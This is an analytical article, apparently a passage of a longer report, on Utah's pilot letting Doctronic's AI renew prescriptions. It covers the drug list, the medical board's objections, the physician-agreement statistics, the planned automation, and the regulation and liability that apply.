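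The list describes drugs, but most reasons to refuse a renewal concern the patient. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), a full medical record may contain information that Surescripts lacks, including laboratory results, new diagnoses, pregnancies and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug.

Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, and starts buying over-the-counter ibuprofen. Surescripts has no record of that purchase, so the drug database can flag the added risk of bleeding only if the patient mentions the ibuprofen.

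A changed diagnosis can also make a listed drug unsuitable. The memorandum gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. These drugs can trigger mania in people with that condition, but the drug is still on the list and the dose still matches the old prescription.

Patients can also give wrong answers in good faith. Black stools can be a sign of stomach bleeding, but a patient who doesn't know this may answer "no" when asked about bleeding. Alan Smith, who chairs the state medical board, warned about the danger of blood thinners in patients who develop ulcers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Smith added that patients' histories have often changed when they return after six months.

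Some facts are unknown even to the patient. A source quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the system can't. Metformin is also on the list, and a patient whose kidney function has declined since the last test could answer every question honestly and still have it renewed with an eGFR below the label's limit.

The memorandum argues that full records would add only modest safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the memorandum itself names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the useful contents of a medical record.

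### Records as a hard or soft requirement

The Office considered requiring either the patient's record or a free video visit with a physician before any automated renewal. It decided against this because many people who might benefit have no regular doctor. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah don't have one. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the visit, allow them to decline both, and record the reason when they do. Hospitals face the same choice between a hard stop and a soft alert.

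The Office defends the softer option by pointing out that others also renew prescriptions without full records. Utah pharmacists, for example, can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. But the Office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

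The memorandum then proposes much more precise rules for a few drugs:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with other drugs of its kind.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and medical procedures. Any "yes" should send the patient to a physician. Renewals should also require current laboratory results, a physician's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year.
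- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.
- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should never be renewed automatically for short courses, and long-term prednisone should require regular visits.

Rules like these are well suited to being checked by separate code, because a program can tell whether a test result is on file and how old it is. But the rules omit some similar drugs. Ticagrelor is on the permitted list and also increases bleeding, but the rule for clot-preventing drugs doesn't name it, so a programmer who copied the rule exactly would screen patients on clopidogrel but not those on ticagrelor. The blood test rule also covers chlorthalidone but not hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic on the same list.

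The state later told the medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that it had removed one drug from the list and clarified the process for some others. The slides don't name the drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several have come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

### The medical board's letter

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Their letter is dated 20 April, though the Philadelphia Inquirer dates it to March. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that without this, people may stay on outdated treatment for years.

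Doctronic had argued the opposite in its proposal, which said that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical contact or after asking a standard set of questions. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the practice is safe.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. That is a good answer about phase one, but the board's main concern was what would happen once physicians stopped approving every renewal. For the later phases, officials promised that the state would require evidence of safety before each step and that patients would still see a physician "at regular intervals", but did not specify the intervals.

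Adam Oskowitz and Matt Pavelle run Doctronic. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle called the original drug list "very conservative" and hoped to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system had proved safe. Zach Boyd, head of the Office, said it had since formed a working group with the board.

### Five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as:

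| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer | Considered it overly cautious | 87 |

If no physician had reviewed them, the 65 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy without the extra information, which in some cases was a laboratory result. A second physician looked at these cases and usually thought the information was unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

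The 97% approval rate is generous because only renewals that the first physician questioned got a second review, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 91%, they would probably have questioned some of those. In a fairer comparison from the state's slides, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

A more serious problem with both figures is that physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention ibuprofen, the AI and the physician would both approve the renewal, and the state would count this as agreement. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians similarly says that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe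 to use independently.

The Office's status page, written about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk on a published scale. These results are encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because physicians were there to catch mistakes and the sample was small. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases suffered a serious error, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400.

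### Whether renewals became automatic

Fierce Healthcare reported that the programme was still in phase one after seven months. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon, but no announcement seems to have followed by early December. On its page for patients, Doctronic already states that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", which was not true of phase one.

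Accounts of the phases also differ. Axios, citing Politico, reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be many more than the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. Under the agreement, physicians review all 1,000 patients in that phase, so a 10% check would cover about 100.

Oskowitz also told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many referrals overly cautious. The 91% agreement rate describes the system before any such change. A looser version would approve some of the cases that the old one referred, where mistakes are most likely. Changes to the written proposal require the Office's approval, but the proposal doesn't give the referral thresholds and allows regular updates to "safety parameters", so the company may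 be able to change the thresholds without asking. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of this kind of gradual change after approval.

Utah has approved more trials. By October, it had programmes with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

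### Who must show that the rules are right

In Utah, this is mostly the company's job. Doctronic's clinicians wrote the drug list, and outside pharmacists and doctors reviewed it before the state approved it. The company must also send the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals, complaints and adverse outcomes. The agreement does not mention First Data Bank, so it assigns nobody to check that the database's interaction rules suit this service.

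Most of this evidence arrives after patients have started using the service. Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. That study tested how well the system diagnosed new complaints, but renewal doesn't require a new diagnosis. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills first.

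The federal position is less clear. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, but the professional must still be able to review it. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

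Doctronic might argue that it meets these conditions in phase one, when a physician reads each recommendation. That would be much harder to argue in phase three, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. The company's executives regard the service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. The newspaper describes the agency's approach as hands-off.

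European rules would probably require more before launch. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs a clinical evaluation and a review by an independent body. The AI Act classifies AI in such devices as high-risk and adds requirements for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. National laws also limit who may prescribe.

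None of these regimes requires formal proof. Utah asks for agreement rates and incident reports, while the FDA and the EU ask makers of medical devices for documented testing and, depending on the risk, clinical evidence. A regulator could reasonably ask for proof that a system obeys the simpler limits, such as the list of permitted drugs, but clinicians would still have to decide whether ketorolac belongs on that list.

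### Liability for a wrong rule

When a doctor renews a prescription carelessly, the patient can sue the doctor. A prescription renewed through Doctronic may carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient. The agreement protects that doctor from certain kinds of professional discipline for relying on the AI. Patients can still sue the company, and the agreement requires the company to cover claims against the Office and the licensing division.

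Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals are currently free, so the cap would have been $200 for someone who used only that service. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It later reported in slides that the terms had changed to clarify liability, but did not give the new wording.

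Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that American courts have not worked out whether to hold the company to the same standard as a doctor, mainly because nobody has brought them such a case.

EU law is clearer for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. A formal proof might help a company show that its software never renewed an unlisted drug, but it would be no defence against a claim that the drug should never have been on the list.
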